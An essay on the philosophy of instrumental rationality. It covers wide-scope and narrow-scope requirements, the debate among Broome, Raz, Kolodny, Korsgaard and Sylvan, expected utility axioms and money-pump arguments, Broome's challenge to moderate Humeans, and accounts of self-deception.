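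A similar puzzle arises about belief. If people ought to believe whatever follows from what they already believe, then anyone who believes that the earth is flat ought to believe it, because every proposition follows from itself.

The usual remedy is to move the "ought". On the "wide-scope" version, which John Broome made prominent, it governs the whole conditional:

> You ought to make it true that, if you intend an end and believe that you will achieve it only if you intend a certain means, you intend that means.

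Let E stand for "you intend the end", B for "you believe that you will achieve it only if you intend the means", and M for "you intend the means", with O( ) for "you ought to make it true that". The two requirements are then:

- Narrow scope: (E and B) → O(M)
- Wide scope: O((E and B) → M)

For the ruler, E and B are both true. Given the narrow-scope requirement, O(M) follows by modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer "q" from "if p, then q" and "p". The wide-scope requirement doesn't allow this inference, because its conditional is inside the "ought". It implies only that the ruler ought to avoid combining E and B with not-M. He can do so by giving up his intention to stay in power, revising his belief about what staying in power takes, or intending to kill. If murder is wrong and his belief is well founded, he should give up his intention to stay in power.

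The wording of B matters as well. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth may know that this will hurt, but she can pull it without *intending* to cause pain. She need only intend to use her instruments, whereas Macleod's dentist intends the pain. It must also be necessary to intend the means now. A new doctoral student isn't incoherent if she doesn't yet intend to submit the paperwork required when her dissertation is finished. Raz thought that people may reasonably delay even when only one plan would work, as when a smoker believes that he must stop all at once and is still working up the nerve to do it.

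### Does moving the "ought" help?

The wide-scope requirement spares the ruler from having to kill only if he can comply with it in another way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes a ruler who can't give up his intention to stay in power or his belief that this requires killing his rival. He can comply only by intending to kill his rival. If people ought to take whatever means are necessary for doing what they ought to do, he ought to intend to kill him.

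One reply is that even if someone ought to pursue an end, it doesn't always follow that they ought to take the necessary means to it. In an example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, which he can't do without accepting the commission. But if he accepts, he will almost certainly never write the review, so perhaps he ought not to accept. The example is disputed, since one can also argue that he ought both to accept and to write the review.

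Michael Bratman replies instead that people have a reason to be coherent because coherence is part of governing oneself. A ruler who can't give up his end isn't governing himself in that part of his life, so he lacks this reason there, and it can't give him a reason to commit the murder. Bratman admits two difficulties. The ruler still seems irrational if he doesn't intend the means, so there would be a requirement of rationality that he has no reason to meet. And a ruler who doesn't know that he can't give up his ambition might deliberate carefully before choosing murder, which looks a lot like self-governance.

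Perhaps the simplest course is to accept that people sometimes ought to be incoherent. If a college could improve its policies only by killing an old don who blocks every change, most of us would deny that it ought to improve them. Likewise, if the ruler can become coherent only by intending to kill, we can conclude that he ought not to become coherent, since an incoherent ruler who leaves his rival alive seems clearly preferable to a coherent one who kills him.

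Raz had an objection that applies even when the ruler could give up power. Suppose the ruler has a *reason* either to give up his end or to take the means to it. Raz held that people have reason to do whatever would make them conform to the reasons that apply to them. Killing his rival would make the ruler conform to this reason, so he has a reason to kill, as well as a reason to give up power. Raz concluded that Broome couldn't consistently hold both that we have a wide-scope reason to be coherent and that our ends give us no reason to take the means to them.

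Broome answered with the example of killing oneself to stop being hungry. Eating lunch and suicide would both conform to a reason not to feel hungry, but Broome thought it obvious that this gives nobody any reason at all to choose suicide. Raz was among those who think there may be such a reason, and that it sounds odd only because so much outweighs it. He doubted that the example would be as convincing if the person's only reason to live were that a flower needed watering that evening.

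But if Raz can say this about suicide, wide-scope theorists can likewise say that the ruler has a reason to kill, though one so weak that nobody would ordinarily mention it. Rippon (2011) avoids conceding even this weak reason by rejecting the kind of principle Raz relied on. On Rippon's view, someone can have a reason to be coherent without having any reason to take the means or to give up the end. This answer is more attractive, at least to anyone who shares Broome's reaction to the hunger case.

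Another objection is that the wide-scope requirement does not distinguish between ways of complying. The ruler could comply by persuading himself, against all the evidence, that his rival is harmless, but this seems less rational than giving up power or intending the murder. Giving up power can also look more like escaping from a requirement than meeting it. A wide-scope theorist can answer that the requirement only rules out a combination of attitudes, and that other standards apply to each attitude. A ruler who deceived himself this way would be coherent, but he would violate a requirement to believe what the evidence supports.

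It is harder to say why anyone should care about coherence for its own sake. Reasons for a belief normally show that it is likely to be true, and reasons for an intention normally show that something is worth doing, so it isn't clear what sort of reason could support a *combination* of the two. Way suggests that someone who intends an end but not the means is wasting mental effort, because intending an end involves tracking one's progress and looking out for opportunities. That may give the smoker some reason to make up her mind, but it gives the ruler very little, and other people would not regret his wasted effort. In *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, Way argues that three serious objections to wide scope rest on one assumption about the reasons behind the requirement, and he defends a version without that assumption.

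### The woman who poisons the coffee

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives another example, which tests whether instrumental rationality still applies when the end is bad. A woman intends to kill her boss. She believes that she will succeed only if she intends to poison the office coffee, but she hasn't formed that intention. She knows that she ought to abandon the plan, but she decides to poison the coffee instead. She does something she ought not to do, and she goes against her own judgement. Yet she seems to satisfy *some* requirement, since her intentions now fit with her belief about the coffee.

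Wide-scope theorists can say that she satisfies a requirement of rationality, and that she could have satisfied it just as well by giving up her plan. On Macleod's view, her decision is not rational at all, because her end is not rational. But Macleod leaves out the difference between her and an equally murderous colleague who never chooses a method. Wide-scope theorists can describe that difference, but they still have to explain why it matters.

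Some philosophers think that incoherence is never a fault in itself and only indicates one. Suppose the madman who wants a nuclear war refused to intend to press the button. We could explain what was wrong with him without mentioning coherence, because he shouldn't intend to start a war. This explanation doesn't work so well for harmless ends. A shopper may be free to take either of two equally good cans of beans, so her intention to take the one on the left need not be a mistake. If she intends to take it but won't intend to reach for it, the fault seems to be in the combination. The explanation doesn't help with the poisoner either. She shouldn't intend to kill her boss, but that was just as true before she settled on the coffee, so it can't explain what she seems to have got right.

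#### Kolodny

Niko Kolodny thinks that the demand to be coherent only appears to have authority. On his "transparency account", telling someone that she is irrational means pointing out what she already believes she has reason to do. Suppose the smoker notices that she intends to quit but hasn't decided to stop buying cigarettes. If she thinks about it, she will conclude either that she should stop buying them or that she should give up her plan to quit. The pressure she feels comes from that conclusion. But the conclusion may be false, so she may have no reason to do what she thinks she must.

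Kolodny's account fits the smoker well, but not the poisoner. She concludes that she should give up the killing but ignores that conclusion, so choosing the coffee satisfies no requirement that Kolodny recognises. He could accept this and reply that we are only noticing that her plan has become workable. But having a workable plan seems to be just what the requirement to take the means is about. Bridges, in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency*, also argues that the account fails to explain why rationality seems to have authority if it has none.

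#### Raz

Raz separates two things that philosophers have treated as one under the name of instrumental rationality. One is having reasons to take means. According to his "facilitative principle", when someone has an undefeated reason to do something, she has a reason to follow any one of the plans that would make it possible, whatever her actual ends are. In Raz's example, Annabel cares only about her career and not about feeding her two-year-old, but she still has a reason to buy food for the child because she has a reason to feed it. The poisoner has the end but no reason to pursue it, so she has no reason to tamper with the coffee.

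The other thing is functioning well as an agent. Raz imagines someone who has resolved to buy a car and knows that she can't buy it without making an offer, but never intends to make one. He describes this as a defect in carrying out decisions, whether or not the car is worth buying, and argues that the same kind of defect can occur without a failure to take means. A teacher who believes that she should care about teaching well but can't bring herself to care suffers from weakness of will. So does a teacher who cares but doesn't write the comments on essays that she thinks good teaching requires. Since the first teacher's failure to adopt an end and the second's failure to take a means are both weakness of will, Raz concludes that there is no distinct standard of instrumental rationality.

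Critics asked why a person who functions badly doesn't have a reason to correct this. In the poisoner's case, that might be a reason to use the poison. Raz replied in his *Reprise* that a capacity can be valuable even if some uses of it are not. Hearing is valuable, for example, but hearing a particular sound may not be. He argued that being good at working out the means has no value for a would-be murderer. He allowed that we might admire a murderer's skill, but thought this was a separate matter. On Raz's view, the poisoner may be functioning better in one respect than her indecisive colleague, but this is in no way good and gives her no reason to go on.

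Sobel objects that Raz has not shown instrumental rationality to be a myth. At most, Raz's examples show that people make the same mistake when they fail to adopt ends they recommend to themselves. We could widen the notion of instrumental rationality to cover this. All such mistakes are failures to follow one's own advice, not failures to see what is valuable. Raz dismissed the suggestion as wordplay, partly because someone who dithers has not yet recommended anything to herself. He is right about ditherers, but his weak-willed teacher knows what she thinks she should care about. Sobel's distinction between carrying out a view and having the right view applies to her, and it also separates the poisoner's planning from her purpose.

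#### Consistent beliefs

R. Jay Wallace tried to explain the requirement as one of consistency among the woman's beliefs. Before she decides to poison the coffee, she believes that it is possible for her to kill her boss, that this is possible only if she intends to poison the coffee, and (if she is aware of her own intentions) that she doesn't intend to. Those beliefs can't all be true. When she forms the intention, she can drop the last belief, which removes the conflict. Wallace can therefore say that she satisfies a requirement of consistency without implying that she has a reason to poison anybody.

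Raz doubted that this identifies what is wrong with people who don't take the means. Believing that something impossible is possible is usually harmful because one may waste effort on it. But someone who isn't going to take the means won't make any effort, so the false belief does little damage.

John Brunero's alternative appeals to the intention itself. The woman believes she will kill her boss only if she intends to use the coffee. If she intends to kill but doesn't intend to use the coffee, her incoherence guarantees that either her belief is false or her intention to kill will fail. Choosing the coffee removes that guarantee. This seems a good account of what she achieves, but it gives no one else a reason to want her to achieve it, and perhaps gives her none either.

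#### Korsgaard

Korsgaard (1997) argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that the instrumental principle, which requires people to take the means to their ends, can hold only if there are also ends that people are required to have. She traces the authority of both requirements to autonomy, the agent's capacity to govern herself. Wallace (2001) calls this approach extremely ambitious. In his summary, choosing to do something means accepting a general principle about which features of one's circumstances give one a reason to do it, so anyone who makes choices is committed to Kant's moral law as well as to taking the means to their ends.

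The moral law presumably forbids the poisoner's plan. Whether she satisfies any requirement by choosing the coffee depends on how closely Korsgaard's two requirements are connected. Perhaps an instrumental requirement exists as long as at least some ends are required, in which case the poisoner could satisfy it while violating the moral law. Or perhaps each end has to be acceptable before anyone is required to take the means to it. That would be close to Macleod's linkage thesis, and the poisoner would satisfy neither requirement. Raz thought his view was close to Korsgaard's in that a goal can affect a person's reasons only if it is worth pursuing. But he accused her of ignoring the fact that people who don't take the means to their ends seem irrational whatever those ends are worth.

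A sceptic can attack Korsgaard's argument at an earlier step, by denying the instrumental norm it starts from. *Against All Reason* argues that it must be reasonable to expect people to comply with such a norm and possible for them to violate it, and concludes that no interpretation meets both conditions. Violation might be a problem because if a man never reaches for the glass in front of him, it is doubtful that he really aims to drink from it now. Raz replied to a worry of this kind that most ends are more complicated than having a drink. A man who has planned for years to write a novel, feels guilty about not starting and still doesn't start may well have the end without taking the means.

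#### Sylvan

In *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Sylvan tries to do without an instrumental requirement while keeping the idea that an agent's attitudes should have a rational structure. Sylvan argues that much of what philosophers call taking means is really doing part of an activity or meeting a precondition for it. Someone who lays toy blocks to build a house is already building it, so laying a block is part of the activity, while buying the blocks is a precondition. Treating one's own actions purely as means is more unusual, and Sylvan thinks it involves alienation, as when a factory worker goes through motions for pay but sees no value in them.

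Sylvan also argues from the value of rationality. If rationality always makes an attitude better in some way, it can't consist merely in being useful for an end. A bad cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Likewise, an intention is no better just because it serves a goal. Raz rejects the premise that rationality always makes an attitude better, since he thinks rationality about the means to murder has no value at all.

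Sylvan proposes instead that rational people act *for the sake of* values they hold dear, such as equality or wisdom, and that their smaller actions get their meaning from those values. Suppose the poisoner acts for the sake of revenge. Sylvan suspects that moral requirements don't follow from the structure of practical reason, so the poisoner's decision may be rational relative to what she values, even if there are conclusive objections to valuing it. If she sees nothing in the killing that matters to her, Sylvan would allow that she may be very skilled and may reason well about what poisons do, but would not call her practically rational.

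When the poisoner does value revenge, it is hard to see how much Sylvan's view differs from the standard one. If she sets out to poison the coffee and forgets to buy any poison, Sylvan can say that she has neglected a precondition of acting for the sake of revenge, where most philosophers would say that she has failed to take a means to it. The factory worker's case doesn't clearly distinguish the two views either, because she may be working for the sake of her children.

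The accounts differ when the agent sees no value in the end at all. Sobel gives a harmless example against Raz. You think it is crazy to go to a certain party, but you decide to go anyway. If you are going, you should bring beer, and you forget. You have made a practical mistake, even though you saw no value in going and so no value for the beer to serve. Sobel mentions a possible reply, that adopting an end may involve treating it as valuable even when one believes it isn't. Without some such addition, neither Raz's account nor Sylvan's seems to explain the mistake, while a requirement to make one's means fit one's ends explains it easily. A poisoner who saw no point in killing her boss, decided to do it anyway and forgot the poison would have made the same mistake, even though the result would be good.

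## What does decision theory demand of an agent's goals?

In the examples so far, an agent usually has one end and one means that she thinks necessary for it. Most choices involve competing ends or uncertain means. The smoker might try nicotine patches, which are cheap but often fail, or a clinic that works better but uses up the money for her children's holiday. Decision theory is the formal study of such choices. Its orthodox version is expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. If instrumental rationality alone could rule out any ends, one would expect this theory to rule them out.

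### The axioms and the theorem

The theory starts from preferences. Someone who prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam judges Bangkok the more desirable holiday. She may also have preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out axioms for such preferences, which are now usually stated as four:

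- Completeness: given any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if she ranks B between A and C, then there is some lottery between A and C that she likes exactly as much as B.
- Independence: if she likes A at least as much as B, then she likes a lottery between A and C at least as much as the same lottery with B in place of A.

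Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function represents them. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and it represents the person's preferences when they always prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) presents a version of the proof that the proof checker Lean has verified.

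The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows how utilities are derived from preferences. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok must get 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. If we give them 1 and 5 instead, Bangkok gets 4. Only the relative distances between utilities are meaningful. Utility in this sense represents the traveller's preferences, not pleasure or benefit, and she needn't calculate anything.

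People have doubted each axiom. It isn't obvious that a rational person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, as completeness requires. Continuity seems wrong to people who say they would never risk their lives for $10, though the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Independence is often the most controversial, largely because of an example that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets, and the prizes are as follows:

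| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer lottery 2 to lottery 1, because lottery 2 pays $2,400 for certain, but prefer lottery 3 to lottery 4, both of which may pay nothing. No utility function allows both preferences. The first implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.01 × u($0), and the second implies that it is smaller. Yet these people don't seem irrational, since winning nothing may well feel worse after turning down a certain $2,400.

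### Any end will do

The axioms don't specify what A, B and C are. Morris and Ripstein point out in *Practical Rationality and Preference* that someone who wants to help others or set up just institutions can use the theory too, although textbook examples often involve money, which can suggest that it is about selfish people. Someone with Hume's imaginary preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger can also use it. If the scratch has a utility of 0, the destruction of the world 0.5, and an ordinary day 1, this person is indifferent between certain destruction and a coin toss between the scratch and an ordinary day. He satisfies every axiom if he ranks all lotteries by expected utility.

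Decision theory applies even to Ahab. If killing the whale has a utility of 1 for him and every other outcome has a utility of 0, he should accept any plan that raises his chance of killing it from 10% to 11%, including one that will certainly drown his crew.

### Money pumps

The theorem gives no reason to satisfy the axioms. *There are no coherence theorems* stresses that a representation theorem of this kind doesn't mention exploitation or choices that are sure to leave the agent worse off. Money-pump arguments are a separate attempt to show that violating the axioms is irrational.

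In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a job candidate in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, because it is more prestigious for only slightly less money. For the same reason, she prefers the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because it pays a lot more. The dean charges her $20 for each exchange, and she trades the full professorship for the assistant post, the assistant post for the associate post, and the associate post for the full professorship. She ends up $60 poorer with the job she started with, and the dean can offer her the same trades again.

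If she knew the dean's plan, she could escape this version by seeing where the trades were leading and stopping after the first. A fair test has to let her know the plan in advance, since being exploited by someone who knows more than you isn't necessarily a sign of irrationality. Gustafsson therefore describes another version, which works even on people who plan ahead. In the candidate's case, the dean announces that he will first offer to let her keep the full professorship for $20, and that he will make no more offers if she accepts. If she refuses, he will offer to exchange it for the associate post, and if she refuses again, for the assistant post, both free of charge.

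She reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take the assistant post, since she prefers it to the full professorship. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and she would take the associate one. That makes the first offer a choice between the associate post and the full professorship minus $20. If she prefers the full professorship to the associate post by more than $20, she pays, even though she could have kept the professorship for free by refusing all three offers.

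Gustafsson thinks there are compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, and something close to one for continuity. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) is more sceptical, noting that Gustafsson uses completeness to argue for the other axioms, and that Petersen has since proposed a rule of choice that protects people with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

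Suppose a translator can't rank a job in Lisbon against one in Oslo. She might exchange Lisbon for Oslo, and then Oslo for Lisbon at a slightly lower salary, without choosing something she liked less than what she was giving up. She could avoid this loss by following a rule to refuse anything worse than an option she had already turned down. But Gustafsson assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get, which conflicts with this rule because it depends on what she could have had earlier. The argument against the candidate's circular preferences doesn't rely on completeness, so this dispute doesn't affect it.

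*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also argues that satisfying the axioms can take more effort than it is worth, because for many utility functions, working out which choices comply takes an impractical amount of computation. Someone who rarely meets a dean like this one might reasonably put up with a few inconsistencies.

### Ten units on Tuesday

Parfit's hedonist, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, is a useful test of what money-pump arguments can show. Suppose he needs an operation that will cause 10 units of pain on Tuesday or 1 unit on Wednesday. On Monday he prefers to have it on Tuesday.

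In the first version, he starts to mind Tuesday's pain at midnight, when Tuesday begins. He would pay up to $10 to avoid each unit of pain that he minds. He has an appointment for Wednesday that will cause 1 unit of pain. On Monday he doesn't yet mind Tuesday's pain, so he would pay up to $10 to move the appointment to Tuesday, and the clinic charges him $5. On Tuesday morning he faces 10 units of pain, which he now minds. He would pay up to $90 to have 1 unit on Wednesday instead, and the clinic charges him $50. He ends up with his original Wednesday appointment and $55 less.

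In Gustafsson's money-pump arguments the agent's preferences stay the same throughout, so this isn't one of them. If the hedonist foresees his change of heart, he won't pay $5 on Monday for an appointment he will cancel, though he might pay $9 for one that nobody can change. The loss wouldn't count against his indifference itself either, since his preferences satisfy all four axioms on Monday and again on Tuesday. A theatregoer who always prefers comedies on Mondays and tragedies on Tuesdays would also pay to exchange her Wednesday ticket and then pay to change it back, although neither preference is strange.

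Now suppose that his indifference is stable, so that he gives Tuesday pain no weight even on Tuesday. This utility function describes him:

> u = m − 10w

Here m is the money he has gained or lost, in dollars, and w is the number of units of pain he suffers on days other than Tuesday. The Tuesday operation has a utility of 0 and the Wednesday operation has a utility of −10. Even a 1% chance of the Wednesday operation, with no operation otherwise, has an expected utility of −0.1, so he would rather be certain of agony on Tuesday.

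He satisfies every axiom. His preferences are complete and transitive because he ranks all lotteries by a single number, their expected utility. They are continuous because, as the chance of the better of two outcomes rises from 0 to 1, the expected utility passes through every value between the utilities of the two outcomes. They satisfy independence because replacing one prize in a lottery with a better one raises the expected utility, whatever the other prizes are.

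Nobody can turn him into a money pump either. He pays for an exchange only if his utility after paying is at least as high as before, so no finite series of exchanges can leave him with his original appointment and less money, which has a lower utility. The clinic can still charge him $9 to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday. Most people would say that it had taken his money and given him ten times the pain, but his own utility has risen from −10 to −9, and he will never pay to go back.

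Money-pump arguments show people that their preferences leave them with something they like less than what they could have kept. These arguments may well show that the candidate's circular preferences are irrational. But the stable hedonist's preferences never leave him worse off in this way, so the arguments give him no reason to change.

### Which outcomes are different?

Even the case against the candidate depends on how we describe her options. Broome (1993), *Can a Humean be moderate?*, uses "Humean" for someone who believes that no preference is irrational on its own. An extreme Humean stops there, while a moderate one adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational. Moderates accept that preferences about means should match preferences about results, and that preferences should be consistent with one another, as the axioms of decision theory require. Broome argues that they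 can't hold this position.

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, presents Broome's argument through the case of Maurice. Maurice would choose staying home over visiting Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying home. His preferences seem to go in a circle, like the candidate's. But Maurice says that staying home would be cowardly if he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. If these are two different outcomes, his ranking is consistent. Staying home instead of visiting Rome comes first, then Rome, then mountaineering, and last staying home instead of mountaineering.

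Maurice's explanation is reasonable, but anyone could redescribe outcomes in the same way. The candidate could say that a full professorship is a different outcome when the alternative is an assistant post. She could also count paying $20 for a job she might have kept for free as a distinct outcome, worse than the associate post, and so refuse the dean's first offer. People who violate independence in Allais's example can count winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 as a worse outcome than simply winning nothing. If any difference in circumstances can make an outcome different, no pattern of choices violates the axioms, and the demand for consistency is empty.

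Broome saw two ways to prevent this. One is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to let people distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but require them to be indifferent between outcomes whose differences don't justify a preference. Either way, some preferences are irrational whatever else the person prefers, which is what a Humean denies. Broome concluded, in a passage that Mamou quotes, that a moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean". Gustafsson adopts a rule much like Broome's first one, because without such a rule his arguments could never show that anyone is irrational.

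The same issue has come up recently in statistics, in a debate over whether the value of an outcome may depend on what would have happened under a different decision. A doctor might think a patient's death after treatment is worse if the patient would have lived without it. Critics objected that such preferences can be intransitive and open to money pumps. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) proves that these preferences satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms once the description of each outcome includes what would have happened under the alternatives.

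Broome's rules also change the verdict on the stable hedonist. He minds one unit of pain on Wednesday and is indifferent to one unit on Tuesday. If the day of the week can't justify a preference, his two pains count as the same outcome under Broome's first rule. He then prefers avoiding that outcome to suffering it and is also indifferent between the two, which is inconsistent. But this verdict requires first deciding that the day doesn't matter, and a Humean will say that the hedonist should decide that for himself.

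### Dreier's formal account

James Dreier, who is sympathetic to Hume, tried to save the moderate position by defending decision theory as a purely formal account of rationality, which requires preferences to fit together but doesn't restrict their content. He thought Broome's rules too restrictive. On his account, whether staying home is one outcome or two depends on whether Maurice cares about what he is turning down. We can ask him to compare mountaineering with staying home after turning down Rome. He could never face this choice, but if he prefers staying home, his other preferences support the distinction and he is consistent. If he simply hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, or had noticed but didn't care about the difference, he is irrational.

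Mamou objects that this test can fail people who seem reasonable. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice, but for a different reason. She prefers the mountains to staying home because she loves skiing, and Rome to the mountains because she loves Rome. But being in Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed home. She never prefers staying home to the mountains, so she fails the test that Maurice passes. Dreier could reply that the outcome to divide in her case is Rome rather than home, and test her preferences about that. Mamou grants that Dreier could extend the test to all such comparisons, but thinks it would then demand far too much of people before they could count as rational.

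Mamou still thinks that moderate Humeans can answer Broome. Standard decision theory assumes that the description of a choice already includes everything relevant to the agent, so it doesn't address whether the description is legitimate. It needs a further theory of how agents represent their options. Such a theory could describe Maurice as distinguishing two ways of staying home without implying that he should or shouldn't.

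This seems the best reply to Broome. He is right that we can't tell whether people are consistent just by watching what they choose. But if there are facts about what they care about, those facts can determine which outcomes are different for them, and the candidate can't make her choices consistent by inventing a distinction that means nothing to her. A weakness of this reply is that somebody who sincerely cared about every such distinction would count as consistent whatever she chose. The hedonist, who sincerely cares what day it is, also counts as consistent.

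### Does the theory already judge ends?

Philosophers such as David Gauthier treat expected utility theory as spelling out the view that reason's only role is instrumental. Jean Hampton, in *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason* (1994), objects that the theory is not neutral because it already contains norms about ends.

Decision theory requires, among other things, that preferences be transitive, so an agent who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Suppose a man values solitude above friendship, friendship above fame, and fame above solitude, each for its own sake. He has made no mistake about means, so the requirement that he change this ordering applies to his final ends. An instrumentalist might say that he should change it to avoid losing money to people who would charge him for trade after trade around the cycle, but that is a reason only if he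 is likely to meet such people.

Independence raises a similar problem. People who choose lotteries 2 and 3 may care about a guarantee, but the theory allows this only if we count the guarantee as part of the outcomes. In Lara Buchak's rival theory, people who value the results equally can still give different weight to the risk of a bad one. If that is reasonable, orthodox theorists go beyond telling people how to get what they want and impose one view of how much security should matter.

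A defender of the formal account can reply that the norms of decision theory only restrict combinations of ends. Someone may value solitude, friendship and fame, as long as he ranks them in some order. This reply shows that the norms don't rule out any particular end, but not that they are merely instrumental, since a demand for orderly ends is still a demand about ends. In *The Authority of Reason*, Hampton (1998) goes further, denying that anyone can make sense of instrumental reasons without appealing to some objective authority.

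Hampton's objection challenges the view that reason is only about means. It is much less useful for criticising the madman's wish for a nuclear war, since he can satisfy all these norms while ranking that war first.

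## Does it matter whether the agent knows that the end is irrational?

Two people with the same bad end may have opposite opinions of it. Decision theorists don't consider this difference, because they take an agent's ranking of outcomes as given. A gambler who is convinced that roulette will pay off his debts shows subconscious irrationality, in which the agent doesn't recognise what is irrational about an end or motive. Another, who thinks his gambling is ruinous and pointless but goes to the casino anyway, shows self-aware irrationality, which is pursuing an end while judging that it is irrational to pursue it.

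People can also be wrong about what their end is. Suppose a woman works every weekend and sincerely says she does it for her children, but mostly she is avoiding her husband.

Some people fail to see that their end is irrational without deceiving themselves. Parfit's hedonist, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, has all his facts right. Self-deception is harder to understand, because self-deceived people seem to have everything they need to see the truth.

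### Self-deception

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), Ellen says she is doing well in her biology class. She never looks at her test results, because she "knows" she got everything right. When her teacher tries to speak to her after class, she rushes off. She ignores his email about her performance and dreads opening it.

It is natural to describe Ellen as lying to herself, but this description raises two paradoxes. A liar believes one thing and tries to make the victim believe the opposite, so if Ellen is both liar and victim, she must believe both that she is failing and that she isn't. Philosophers call this the static paradox. The dynamic paradox concerns how she could succeed in deceiving herself. A trick rarely works on someone who knows the plan, and Ellen would know the plan because it is hers. A few philosophers have concluded that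 self-deception is impossible.

Spreading the deception over time avoids both problems. Suppose a corrupt official destroys the records of what she did and forges innocent diary entries, expecting to forget about it. A year later she reads the diary and believes it. She never holds both beliefs at once, and by the time the plan works she has forgotten it. But Ellen's case is different because she is dodging her teacher now.

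The philosopher Donald Davidson accepted that self-deceivers hold contradictory beliefs and deceive themselves intentionally. His example was Carlos, who has good evidence that he will fail his driving test. As Baghramian and Nicholson explain in *The Puzzle of Self-Deception*, on Davidson's account this evidence leads Carlos to think that he will probably fail. That thought motivates him to make himself believe that he will pass, for example by turning his attention away from the evidence. The thought that he will probably fail must persist, because it sustains his belief that he will pass.

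Davidson explained how this is possible by proposing that the mind is divided. Someone can believe a claim and also believe its denial without ever putting the two together. Davidson thought that a boundary keeps Carlos's two beliefs apart. The boundary also separates the welcome belief from the principle that he should believe whatever his total evidence best supports, which would otherwise make him give that belief up.

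Other philosophers have divided the mind more drastically, into parts with their own beliefs and plans. Sissela Bok objected that if one part can deceive another, we may have to explain how each part deceives itself, and so on without end. This objection is weaker against Davidson's boundary, which separates attitudes rather than person-like parts. But Correia, in *From Self-Deception to Self-Control* (2014), still considers the boundary ad hoc, and Davidson admitted that he postulated divisions because he saw no other way to explain irrationality.

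On Alfred Mele's account, people can deceive themselves without having a divided mind or intending to deceive. Suppose Allison believes that her daughter has no learning difficulties, although her evidence suggests otherwise. Her belief is false, and she holds it because her wish for it to be true has biased how she handles the evidence. She might dwell on one good school report and find excuses for three bad ones. Mele originally thought that this was enough for self-deception. In response to critics, he added the conditions that she consciously believes there is a significant chance she is wrong and that she mistakes her biased thinking for properly directed critical reasoning. Together, these conditions are meant to be sufficient for self-deception, but not necessary.

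Neither paradox arises for Allison. She need never have believed that her daughter has difficulties, and she has no plan to fool herself.

Critics reply that people often want something to be true without coming to believe it, so a wish can't be the whole explanation. Mele answers that people demand more evidence for a conclusion when wrongly accepting it would harm them more. Josh loves a certain chocolate and would hate to learn that its makers exploit farmers. If he gave it up wrongly, he would lose a great pleasure, so he is slow to believe that they do. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation, he would lose credibility by eating chocolate made by exploiting farmers, so the same wish would bias him less. Mele's account doesn't predict every case, but those who say that self-deception is intentional also have to explain why people form the intention only on some occasions.

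Ellen is a harder case for Mele, because she avoids the truth so accurately that she seems to know it. He can say that she only suspects it, since a suspicion would be enough for her to pick out which email not to open and would explain the dread. Mele's account explains most of what people like Ellen do by ordinary wishes and biases, which is a good reason to start with it, though some philosophers still insist that such people know the truth.

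### Planning for an end one doesn't recognise

If Davidson is right, a thought that Carlos keeps out of view can still guide what he does. On Mele's account there is no hidden plan, but someone can still act skilfully because each thing she does has a purpose she recognises. Allison may look for flaws in a bad school report because she wants to know whether it is accurate. The woman who works every weekend plans her work well because she is trying to finish the accounts. Her wish to avoid her husband affects how much work she takes on, but she can be a good accountant without being aware of that wish. Some psychologists make the stronger claim that people can pursue goals unconsciously and adjust to changing circumstances. That research is controversial, and philosophers disagree about whether it applies to self-deception.

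She can't ask whether working at weekends is a good way of avoiding her husband, because she doesn't recognise that avoiding him is her end. If she did, she might consider a separation, or try to mend the marriage so that she no longer wanted to avoid him. She also can't notice that the end conflicts with something she cares about more, such as seeing her children. She can therefore do every task efficiently and still use a poor means to her real end.

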